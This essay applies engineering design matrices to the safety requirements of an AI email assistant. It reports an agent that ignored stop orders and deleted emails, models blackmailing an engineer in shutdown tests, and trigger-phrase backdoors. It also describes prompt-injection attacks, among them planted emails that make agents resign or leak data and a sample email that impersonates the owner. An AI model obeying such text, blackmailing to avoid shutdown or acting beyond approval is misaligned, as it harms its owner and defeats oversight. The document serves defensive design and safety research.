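# Giving Each Safety Requirement of an AI System Its Own Component

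## The parts of an AI agent and the safety requirements placed on them

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can only produce text, so an agent that pays bills needs other parts. Tools are the programs that search the mail, write to the calendar or send instructions to the bank. The scaffold is the ordinary program that calls the model, keeps its history and runs the tools named in its output. Many agents also have permission checks, monitors that look for signs of trouble, and people who approve actions.

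A safety requirement is a plain-language description of a harm the whole system must prevent. The builder of an AI agent has to decide which part will prevent each harm. One option is to rely only on training the model to respect every requirement. Engineering design theory suggests instead giving each requirement its own component, which an engineer can examine without understanding the rest of the system.

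Agents are a kind of compound AI system, in which one or more AI models work with ordinary software, tools and people. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, arguing that the best results in AI increasingly came from systems with several components. A program that always fetches three documents and has a model summarise them is a compound system but not an agent, because a programmer chose the steps in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the steps as it goes, so nobody can list beforehand everything the system will do.

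### One step of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Agents for other work follow much the same loop.

Suppose an owner tells an email assistant to pay the electricity bill if it has arrived. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the conversation history, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the owner or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of the mailbox for "electricity". The request is only text in an agreed format, and nothing happens outside the model until the scaffold runs the search. The scaffold then appends the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. The model may next request to open the bill, and after that to pay it. A single instruction can set off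 hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model outputs a message for the owner instead of another request.

A designer can put a permission check between the model's request and the scaffold's execution of it. The model's inputs are less clearly separated, because the developer's rules, the owner's wishes and the body of a stranger's email all reach the model in one sequence of text. Codex gives each message a role, ranked from system and developer down to user and assistant, to indicate how much weight the message should carry. But the ranking works only to the extent that the model has been trained to follow it.

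The history also has a size limit, since a model can process only so much text in one call. When the history grows too long, the scaffold compacts it by replacing it with a shorter record. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary and the scaffold continued from that. If the summary left out a rule the owner had given earlier, the model no longer had the rule.

### Prompt injection

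Because instructions and data arrive in the same form, a model can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a model reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The name, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

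OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a second model to invent attacks on its browser agent. One attack placed an email in the user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against the attacks it found, but still thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

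Criminals also use this method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published two months later, describes three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft has patched all three.

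Better training makes these attacks succeed less often, but whether that is enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. Simon Willison, a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, says that 99% is a failing grade in application security. If a model resisted 99% of planted instructions and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 100 emails would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learned from failed attempts would have a higher chance of success.

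### An email assistant with five safety requirements

Take an assistant that reads a person's email, keeps the calendar, pays bills and answers questions. Products much like it are on sale. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across whatever apps the user connects. A sensible owner, and a sensible manufacturer, would place at least these requirements on the assistant:

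1. Private mail does not reach outsiders.
2. Text written by strangers does not cause actions.
3. No payment or deletion happens without the owner's approval.
4. The assistant gives no help with dangerous requests.
5. The owner can stop it at any time.

Some of these requirements are broader or vaguer than they look. Private mail can leak without anyone sending a message. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a web address can carry data, and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An assistant that loads an image from an address ending in the owner's account number has disclosed the number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a subtler route, in which the assistant drafts a reply the owner asked for but hides private data in it as non-printing characters, so an owner who read the draft carefully would still send it.

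The requirement about strangers' text also needs interpretation. An electricity bill is written by a stranger, and its amount and account number should affect what the assistant pays. Taken literally, the requirement would forbid the assistant to pay any bill. A workable reading is that strangers may supply facts for an action the owner has asked for but may not choose the action. This reading still allows a forged bill to supply a false account number, which the approval requirement has to catch.

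Approval is already common in commercial agents. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an earlier agent that used a web browser, lists financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events among the actions that call for safeguards such as explicit confirmation. The weakness of approval is the person giving it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and that reviewing an email by voice on a smartwatch is much harder than reading it on a desktop screen.

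Unlike the other requirements, the ban on dangerous help covers what the assistant tells people as well as what it does, and it protects third parties, sometimes from the owner. Whether it applies also depends on the meaning of a request, whereas a payment is a definite event that a program can recognise.

### When the model alone must meet all five

Suppose the designer writes the five requirements into the standing instructions and relies on the model to follow them. One model, working from one history, then produces every tool call and every answer. Now a stranger sends an email claiming that the owner approved the attached invoice this morning. The stranger asks the assistant to pay it and to send last month's bank statement so that the accounts department can match the payment, and adds that any message telling the assistant to stop comes from a faulty test and needs no reply. If the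 model accepts this text as the owner's word, that one mistake breaks four requirements: the assistant pays without approval, leaks private mail, acts on a stranger's instructions, and can't be halted by the owner typing. If the stranger also asked, in the owner's name, for instructions for making a poison, the same mistake could break the fifth.

A real model might well comply with part of such an email and refuse the rest. But nothing outside the model limits the damage to one requirement, and the designer cannot know in advance which requirements the model will still meet.

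The failure can happen without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, set an agent called OpenClaw to work on a large personal inbox. Yue's instruction, which Willison reproduced, was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real one was so big that it triggered compaction, the instruction dropped out of the history, and the agent began deleting emails. Yue typed several orders to stop, without effect, and had to run to the computer the agent was working on, as Ahmed (2026) recounted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

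Two of the five requirements, approval and stopping, failed within minutes of each other. The approval rule existed only as a sentence in the model's history. A typed order to stop works only if the scaffold delivers it in time and the model obeys it. Shutting down the program at the computer, which required neither, stopped the agent.

### Policies, trusted bases and verification

The alternative is to have a component other than the model decide which actions to allow or block. A policy is the explicit set of rules that this component applies, such as "release a payment only if the owner has confirmed this payee and this amount". The same rule in the model's prompt would only be advice. It becomes a policy when a separate program applies it to every payment and the model has no other way to reach the bank.

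That last condition involves the trusted base, which is all the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means only that the guarantee relies on a part, not that the part is reliable. For the payment rule, the trusted base contains the program that applies the rule, the store that holds the bank password, and the screen on which the owner reads the payee's name. It excludes the model, provided the model cannot get at the password. Trusted bases grow easily. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. A claim that the whole agent cannot touch a certain folder therefore relies on each of those tools.

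Verification means showing, by proof, exhaustive check or testing, that a system meets a stated requirement. Proof is much stronger than testing, because it covers every case that its assumptions allow, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. Proof also requires a precise statement of the requirement. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives 30 such statements for systems of cooperating agents, 16 about the agent that coordinates the work and 14 about the life of a single task. They are written in temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order of events. In the paper's example of an automated financial planner, the agent that trades must not invest before another agent has calculated the risk. "No payment before a matching approval" has the same form. Writing such a statement is easier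 than showing that the actual software conforms to it, which is hard to do for a language model with billions of parameters.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences rest on current kinds of language model. They are more hopeful about building a secure system around a model that remains vulnerable, if the system restricts what the agent can do. For the email assistant, this raises the questions of whether a designer can give each of the five requirements its own component, and whether doing so makes the system easier to verify. Designers can examine the first question with a design matrix, a table from design theory that shows which parts of a design affect which requirements. Even if each requirement has its own component, the system may still be hard to verify, because simple components may interact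 in complex ways.

### Separation and redundancy

Separation assigns different requirements to different components, while redundancy assigns several components to the same requirement. The two are easy to confuse because both add parts around the model, and product descriptions often list those parts together.

Suppose the designer of the email assistant moves the bank password into a small program that pays only after the owner confirms on a phone. The approval requirement for payments is now separated, because it depends on that program and no longer on the model. If the designer instead adds a second language model to read every action the first one proposes and block anything that looks wrong, the result is redundancy without separation, because all five requirements depend on two models and none has a component of its own.

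Redundancy makes a failure less likely, as long as the components do not fail together. If each of two models misses one bad payment in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. If the same emails fool both models every time, the pair still misses one in ten. To verify the pair, an engineer has to know how often they fail together, which is harder to establish than how often each one fails.

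Separation limits how many requirements one failure can break and reduces how much of the system an engineer must inspect to judge any one requirement. It does not by itself make a component more reliable. But a requirement that depends on a single component has no backup, so a bug in the payment program would break the approval requirement. A designer can guard against that by having two people confirm each large payment, which adds redundancy inside a separated component and keeps the model out of the trusted base.

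## The design matrix: a test of whether requirements can be met separately

Axiomatic design is a method for judging a design before anyone builds it. A designer lists what the product must do, lists the features that will do it, and marks in a table which features affect which requirements. In *Introduction to Axiomatic Design* (1996), its inventor, the mechanical engineer Nam Suh, dates the method to the mid-1970s and traces it to the question of what good designs have in common. Engineers have since applied it to car parts, software and university departments. The same kind of table can show how much the email assistant's safety requirements depend on one another.

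### Requirements, parameters and the equation between them

Functional requirements, in Suh's definition, are the smallest set of independent requirements that completely describes what a product has to do. Design parameters are the features a designer sets in order to meet them. Constraints are limits that any acceptable design must respect, such as a maximum cost. The equation relating requirements to parameters is

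{FR} = [A]{DP}

where [A] is the design matrix. For a product with two requirements and two parameters, it stands for a pair of equations:

FR₁ = A₁₁DP₁ + A₁₂DP₂

FR₂ = A₂₁DP₁ + A₂₂DP₂

The entry A₁₂ is how much the first requirement changes when the designer changes the second parameter by one unit. Frey and Hirschi (2002), in *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design*, write each entry as a partial derivative, ∂FRᵢ/∂DPⱼ. Designers seldom know these numbers at the start, so they put an X where they expect an effect and a 0 where they expect none.

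The independence axiom requires the designer to keep the functional requirements independent, so that work on one does not disrupt another. Among the designs that satisfy it, the designer uses a second rule, the information axiom, to choose the one most likely to succeed. This is the design with the lowest I = −log₂ p, where p is the probability of meeting the requirements, so a design that is certain to succeed scores zero.

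### Flow and temperature

The standard teaching example is a tap that must deliver water at a chosen flow and a chosen temperature. Suppose an old tap with two valves mixes h litres a minute of hot water at 60 °C with c litres a minute of cold water at 10 °C. The flow is h + c, and the temperature is (60h + 10c)/(h + c). With both valves at 3 litres a minute, the user gets 6 litres a minute at 35 °C. Opening the hot valve by one more litre a minute changes both the flow and the temperature, giving 7 litres a minute at about 38.6 °C. To warm the water without changing the flow, the user has to open the hot valve and close the cold one by the same amount. Because each valve affects both requirements, the design is coupled, and every entry in its matrix is an X.

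An electric shower, by contrast, heats cold water as it passes, with one control for the flow and another for the heater's power. Changing the power does not affect the flow, but changing the flow alters the temperature, because the same power heats twice as much water by half as many degrees. A user who sets the flow first and then the power gets both right in one pass, but if the power is set first, adjusting the flow spoils the temperature. The matrix is triangular, with zeros on one side of the diagonal, and Suh calls the design decoupled. It satisfies the independence axiom as long as the designer sets the parameters in the right order. Designers who do not notice that the order matters change things at random and conclude that the product does not work.

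A thermostatic mixer has a handle for flow and a dial for temperature, and turning one doesn't change what the other controls. Its design matrix has Xs only on the diagonal, so the design is uncoupled.

| | Two-valve tap: hot valve | Two-valve tap: cold valve | Electric shower: flow | Electric shower: power | Thermostatic mixer: handle | Thermostatic mixer: dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | X | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
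| Temperature | X | X | X | X | 0 | X |

The matrix's shape is harder to see with more than a few requirements, because a triangular matrix looks disorderly until someone puts its rows and columns in the right order. An equivalent test is to look for loops. If adjusting the first parameter upsets the second requirement, and fixing the second requirement upsets the first, the design is coupled. A loop can also run through three or more requirements.

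Textbooks usually give the single-lever tap as the example of an uncoupled design. Foley, Puik and Cochran (2017) measured the one in Foley's kitchen for *The Faucet Reloaded*. With the lever halfway between hot and cold, the water came out at 30.5 °C at low flow, 37.4 °C at medium flow and 41.0 °C at full flow. When the dishwasher started, the temperature jumped from 37 °C to almost 51 °C. A thermostatic mixer in the bathroom averaged between 44.4 °C and 44.8 °C at every flow, although the readings varied widely at low flow. Someone who filled in the kitchen tap's design matrix by looking at the lever would have entered a 0 for the effect of the flow setting on temperature, when the correct entry is an X.

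The thermostatic mixer is also relevant to one of Suh's exercises. A fictional Professor Smith adds an automatic controller to a two-valve tap, finds that flow and temperature can now be set separately, and concludes that coupled designs are as good as uncoupled ones. The student has to say whether the new design is coupled. A reasonable answer is that the valves still interact inside, but the user can set flow and temperature independently. So a designer can sometimes get independent controls by putting a component around a coupled part. People who build safety components around a language model are trying to do something similar.

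### Twelve functions in three pieces of aluminium

The independence axiom requires functions to be independent, but it doesn't require a separate part for each one. Suh illustrates this with the beverage can. An expert at a can manufacturer counted 12 functional requirements, including holding the pressure of a fizzy drink, surviving a fall, stacking and having a printable surface. The can has three pieces: a body, a lid and an opening tab. Its design parameters are mostly features of shape, such as wall thickness, the curve of the base and the narrowing at the top, and many of them belong to the same piece of metal. One of the method's corollaries is to combine features in a single part where the functions stay independent.

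*Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005) uses "uncoupled design" differently, as another name for a modular architecture, in which each function has its own physical component. (This is Eun Suk Suh, not Nam Suh.) The can would not be uncoupled under that definition. It is also less certain to satisfy the independence axiom than the example suggests, because the chapter prints no matrix for it and relies on the word of an engineer who had taken the MIT course.

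A puncture in the can lets out the pressure and the drink and leaves it too weak to stack, even if the 12 design parameters were independent. The design matrix records what happens when a designer changes a feature, but not what happens when a part breaks. An engineer who wants to examine each safety requirement alone therefore needs parts that do not fail together, as well as the independent functions that the axiom requires.

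### Two matrices for the email assistant

The matrix needs a sixth row for another functional requirement, getting the owner's tasks done, because the assistant would meet all five of its safety requirements if it were permanently switched off.

If the designer relies on the model alone, the matrix has a single column:

| | Model |
|---|---|
| The owner can stop it | X |
| Payments and deletions need approval | X |
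| Private mail stays private | X |
| Strangers' text causes no actions | X |
| No help with dangerous requests | X |
| The owner's tasks get done | X |

According to one of Suh's theorems, a design with fewer parameters than requirements is either coupled or unable to meet the requirements at all. This applies to a model with billions of adjustable numbers, which counts as one parameter because a design parameter is something a designer can set on purpose, and nobody can reliably pick out the numbers that govern one requirement without affecting the others.

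Now suppose the designer adds four components. A stop switch ends the scaffold program from outside. A permission check examines every tool call before the scaffold runs it, and holds payments and deletions until the owner confirms. Data labels travel with each piece of text and record who may see it and who wrote it. A learned monitor, a second trained model, reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The labels supply two parameters even if one program handles both, just as one piece of the can carries several.

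In the table below, an X in brackets is an entry off the diagonal. The model's column has an X wherever a requirement could fail if someone swapped in a different model, including one that obeyed every stranger.

| | Stop switch | Permission check | Labels: who may see | Labels: who wrote | Learned monitor | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can stop it | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments and deletions need approval | 0 | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
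| Private mail stays private | 0 | (X) | X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strangers' text causes no actions | 0 | (X) | 0 | X | 0 | 0 |
| No help with dangerous requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | X | (X) |
| The owner's tasks get done | 0 | (X) | (X) | (X) | (X) | X |

Two of the bracketed entries are there because labels can't block a call by themselves; the permission check has to read them and refuse it. The designer should therefore decide how the check works before deciding what the labels record. An engineer who examines either label requirement also has to examine the check, since a bug in it could break three requirements at once.

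Four more entries fill the bottom row, because most of the safety components get in the way of work. The check makes the owner confirm a routine bill. One label stops the assistant from sending a bank statement to the owner's accountant until somebody lists the accountant as a permitted reader. The other label holds up a meeting that a new client proposed by email. The monitor may block a harmless question about rat poison. All four entries lie below the diagonal, so the designer can fix the safety components first and then get as much work out of the model as they allow. A designer who loosened the check whenever it slowed the assistant down would be setting the parameters in the wrong order.

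The last bracketed entry is the only one above the diagonal. A learned monitor misses some dangerous requests, and the outcome then depends on whether the model refuses them. Since the monitor also affects the owner's tasks, this entry creates a loop. Suppose the designer retrains the model to be more useful and it refuses less often. The designer then makes the monitor stricter, which blocks more harmless questions and makes the assistant less useful again. Strictly applied, the axiom still classes the whole design as coupled, but the loop now contains only two requirements, whereas the model-only design coupled all six.

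Each zero in the model's column depends on an assumption. The zero for approval is correct only if the model has no other route to the bank and the confirmation screen shows the true payee. The two zeros for labels are correct only if labels stay attached to whatever the model writes after reading a labelled text. The zero for stopping is correct only if the model cannot restart the program. If an assumption is false, its zero becomes an X.

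### Safety requirements that look like constraints

Constraints, unlike functional requirements, need not be independent of one another or of anything else. Suh gives the example of cost, which changes whenever any part changes. An uncoupled design therefore cannot include cost among its functional requirements. It is usually better to set a cost limit and accept any design that stays below it.

Several of the assistant's safety requirements look more like constraints, such as cost, than like functional requirements, such as water temperature. Private mail can leak through any tool or an error log, so the ban on leaks applies to every part. If the ban were treated as a constraint, it would have no row in the matrix, and an engineer would have to check each part against it.

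In the second matrix, the ban has a row because all outgoing data passes through one permission check, which must refuse any message whose labels exclude the recipient. A smaller constraint remains, that no other part may have a way to send data out. Homay (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Axiomatic Design*, distinguishes input constraints, which come from the customer, from system constraints, which result from the designer's own earlier choices. This one is a system constraint, since it results from the decision to rely on one check. The matrix does not show it, although the zeros in the model's column depend on it.

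This doesn't work for cost, because every part adds to it and there is no single place to stop it. So for each safety requirement, it helps to ask whether the harm must pass through a point where a component could stop it. Payments do, and so does dangerous advice, but a component has to recognise dangerous advice to stop it, which is why that row still contains an X for the model.

Sometimes the correction is instead to treat a requirement as a constraint. Foley and colleagues point out that most people washing their hands want warm water and do not care about the exact flow, as long as there is enough. Temperature is then the only requirement, flow is a constraint, and even the two-valve tap is adequate.

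### Writing the requirements, and keeping the matrix true

The method assumes that the functional requirements are independent as the designer writes them. One way to check this for the five safety requirements is to see whether each can fail while the others hold. An assistant that sends a medical letter to the wrong contact leaks private mail without any stranger's involvement. A stranger's email can make the assistant add a false meeting to the calendar without leaking anything. An assistant that misunderstands its owner and deletes a folder breaks only the approval rule. The five requirements pass this check, though one event can still break several of them.

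Taken literally, the requirements about strangers' text and the owner's tasks conflict. No choice of components will satisfy both until the designer adopts the looser reading of the ban, which lets the assistant take the amount to pay from a bill. The axioms don't help with this rewording because, as Homay observes, they apply only once the requirements exist. Homay regards writing the requirements as the hardest step and says later decisions can't repair mistakes made there. Homay also argues that different designers, given the same needs, should arrive at the same top-level requirements. That seems optimistic here, since one competent designer might write "strangers' text causes no actions" and another "only the owner chooses actions", which also forbids the assistant to act on its own ideas.

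A finished matrix can also go out of date. The entries may depend on the current settings, as they do for the two-valve tap, so Suh lets them be functions of the parameters. In *Axiomatic Design*, a 2015 defence of the method, Nordlund, Lee and Kim acknowledge that some entries are unknown and that others change through wear or outside conditions. Foley's dishwasher was an outside condition. For the assistant, a new tool that can also send money would turn the model's zero for approval into an X, even if the permission check stayed the same. The same would happen if the owner grew tired of confirmations and let the assistant press the button.

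In mechanical design, an off-diagonal effect smaller than the tolerance can count as zero, but even a small effect matters when an attacker can keep trying to exploit it. A zero entry that comes from the system's structure, such as keeping the bank password where the model cannot reach it, is therefore worth much more than one that means only that testing found no effect.

### Objections to the independence axiom

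*A model-based approach to associate complexity and robustness in engineering systems* (Göhler, Frey and Howard, 2016) gives a counterexample to Suh's axioms, which he presents as truths that have none. A drilling machine positions its bit more precisely along one axis than along the other. When the workpiece is square to the machine, each axis controls one coordinate of the hole, so the design is uncoupled, and about 95% of holes fall within tolerance. When the operator turns the workpiece by 30 degrees, each axis affects both coordinates, so the design is coupled, but about 97.5% of holes pass because the turn moves some of the error into a direction with tolerance to spare. The coupled design is better by the information axiom, with an information content of about 0.04 bits against 0.07, but the independence axiom would already have ruled it out.

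Nordlund and colleagues had written a year earlier that every proposed counterexample rested on a misunderstanding of the axioms, but they did not go through the examples. A defender might say that the drill has only one requirement, a hole in the right place, and that a design with one requirement always satisfies the independence axiom. This saves the axiom, but then the verdict on a design can depend on how somebody words the requirements.

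Göhler and colleagues simulated 250 designs and tested how well each tolerated random variation. The number of couplings made no significant difference to robustness. Contradiction, where two functions needed the same parameter to move in opposite directions, lowered it. The simulation covered only requirements for which more is always better or less is always better. The paper still regards uncoupled designs as generally more robust.

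The finding is relevant to the assistant because most safety requirements are less-is-better. Training a model to distrust strangers' text reduces both leaks and unwanted actions, so those two requirements are coupled but don't conflict. Refusing dangerous requests and completing the owner's tasks do conflict, and they are the pair left in the loop. But tolerating random variation is different from resisting an attacker who looks for the weak spot. Even when coupling is helpful, one successful email from an attacker can break both requirements.

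Frey and Hirschi directly tested how much harder coupling makes a problem for people. Twelve volunteers moved sliders on a screen to bring gauges into target ranges. With two sliders and two gauges, coupled problems took 40 seconds on average and uncoupled ones took 24. Each added slider and gauge multiplied the time for coupled problems by about 3.4, while the time for uncoupled problems rose linearly. In a pilot with six of each, many people gave up. The time a computer needs to solve the same equations grows much more slowly, roughly with the cube of their number. Frey and Hirschi conclude that the case for avoiding coupling rests on the limits of human thinking and is not a self-evident truth about design.

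That version of the axiom is more modest and easier to believe. It also suits checking an AI agent, where the aim is for an engineer to be able to understand the system one requirement at a time. On this evidence, a loop of two requirements is a nuisance but one of six may be unmanageable, although the sliders followed fixed linear rules and nobody was tampering with them.

The evidence for the method in practice is mixed. Suh describes a refrigerator that was given a second fan so that its two compartments no longer shared one. It cooled a small amount of water in 37 minutes, compared with 58 for a conventional model. Advocates have collected many such cases, but they chose the cases themselves. Jones (2017), in *Axiomatic Design of Space Life Support Systems*, a NASA study, notes that most designs are somewhat coupled and that engineers think well of many mature designs that are strongly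 coupled. Akay and Kim (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Better Use of Axiomatic Design*, are sympathetic to the method but report that industry has hardly adopted it. Many real designs do not fit neatly into the three classes, and the matrix entries are hard to quantify when the requirements have different units or are stated only in words.

Physical limits explain some of the coupling in machines. Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, argues that natural phenomena keep mechanical systems such as jet engines from being as modular as computer chips, and that the difference seems to depend on how much power a system needs to operate. Hölttä and colleagues add limits on weight and space. A permission check weighs nothing and gives off no heat that other components must remove, so the designer of an email assistant has more freedom to separate functions than the designer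 of an engine. Separating them still causes delays and refusals, which appear in the bottom row of the matrix.

### Parnas and the decisions likely to change

Software engineers have their own tradition of dividing systems, which starts from a different question. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that splitting a program into modules helps only if the programmer uses the right criterion. In the central passage, which the podcaster Normand reads out in *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules*, Parnas advises programmers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and design each module to hide one of them from the rest, instead of starting with a flow chart and making each step a module.

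Dividing the email assistant by its flow chart would give modules for reading mail, planning, acting and replying. Private mail passes through all four, so the requirement to protect it would depend on every module. Parnas's rule would instead give a module for each decision that may change, such as the bank's interface, the owner's rules on which payments need approval, and the company's choice of model supplier. The module that hides the approval rules would be very close to the permission check in the second matrix, and an engineer would have less to recheck when those rules change.

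The two methods would divide other parts differently. Suh's columns follow what the product must do, and a requirement can stay the same for years while every decision behind it changes. Attack techniques change constantly, so the rule would have the designer hide whatever depends on them in one module. That is impossible if the model's training, the monitor and the labels all have to change when new attacks appear. A design can also hide its decisions well and still fail Suh's test. For example, putting the language model in its own module would still leave an X in every row that depends on the model's judgement.

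Parnas requires more than the design matrix does in one respect, because a module must be a separate piece of the program, with its internals hidden from the other pieces. A design parameter can be a feature such as the curve at the bottom of a can, which nobody can take out and inspect separately. Someone who wants to examine the approval requirement alone needs the permission check to be a module as well as a column in the matrix.

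## Why one trained model couples many requirements

A programmer can take the permission check out of the email assistant and read it, but nobody can do this with the part of a language model that keeps private mail private, because every answer and tool call depends on largely the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This is why the model has a single column in the design matrix. Developers have tried several ways to separate requirements during training, but the separation helps an engineer examine the finished model only if it is still there when training ends.

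### What one training step does

Training scores the model's output with a number called the loss, which is lower when the output is closer to what the developer wants. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases.

Suppose a developer trains the assistant's model on examples of asking for approval, with loss L_A, and also cares about finishing tasks, with loss L_T. A step of size η on the approval examples changes the weights by −η∇L_A. To a first approximation, it changes the task loss by

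ΔL_T ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_T)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Take a toy model with two weights, whose gradients are (2, 1) for approval and (1, −3) for tasks. The sum is 2 − 3 = −1. With η = 0.01, the step lowers the approval loss by 0.05 and raises the task loss by 0.01. Training for approval leaves task completion alone only if the sum happens to be zero.

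This is an off-diagonal entry of the design matrix, calculated for a single training step. The developer picks the examples but not the gradients, which depend on everything the model has already learned and change as training goes on. Nobody can add up the effects of thousands of steps in advance, so researchers have to train models to find out the combined effect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

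Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. (Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.) They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave advice that could injure the user.

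In two control experiments, the trained copies behaved normally. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with user requests that said it was for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change. The change depended on what the answer implied about whoever gave it, since insecure code helps a teacher who asks for bad examples but not an unsuspecting user.

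In another run, the training data contained insecure answers only where the request included a trigger phrase. The trained model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on bad medical advice and confined the damage to medical advice by adding a penalty whenever the model's answers on other subjects moved away from the original ones. Without the penalty, training favoured a broad change in behaviour, which fitted the medical examples just as well with a smaller adjustment to the weights.

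*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined how fine-tuning changes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions, with moderate to high overlap, as one would expect if the training had changed something both kinds of prompt use. The team also varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to find a run that learned the task equally well and did less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example.

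The harm varied across questions, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict the variation from the model's activations before the narrow training. A developer might eventually use such predictions to decide what to retest. For now, a supplier that fine-tunes the email assistant's model for any purpose, even to write pushier sales emails, has reason to retest all five safety requirements.

### Alignment training that stays narrow

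Training for good conduct often has the opposite problem. Anthropic had found that its Claude models and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer whose affair it had read about in company email. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this behavior to a gap in safety training. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of that training was chat without tools, and it did not carry over well to a model that used them.

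The team first generated about 10,000 transcripts of situations much like the tests, kept those in which the assistant behaved properly, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues regard such training as risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the misalignment in place.

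A very different dataset did as well with 3 million tokens. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, without facing any temptation or using tools itself. The model trained on this advice also had the best overall score on an older version of the company's alignment audit. The quality of the answers mattered a good deal. Before training, the team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

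In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Gains from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well.

These results are encouraging, but seven months later Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen a small example in one of the tests, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

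So training on insecure code can change a model's conduct everywhere, while thousands of examples of good conduct may change it in only one kind of scene. The likely explanation is that any set of examples fits many different rules. Ten thousand refusals to sabotage a rival fit "be trustworthy", but they also fit "refuse when the scene looks like this". Training produces whichever rule is easiest to reach from what the model has already learned, and the developer's intention doesn't directly affect which rule that is. In the security-class experiment, the same code had different effects when the surrounding request changed its meaning, which fits this explanation.

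Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on different documents about the models' intended values, then applied identical alignment fine-tuning. Two models could still end up with different values. The design-matrix entry for a training change therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the change itself.

This coupling does not make individual failures hard to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). The agents worked on one failure at a time. Their best methods significantly reduced each one while largely preserving general ability, and outperformed methods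 from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. A designer who wanted to meet the ten requirements separately would also need to know how training against each failure affects the other nine. There are 90 such effects, such as the effect on flattery of training against deception.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

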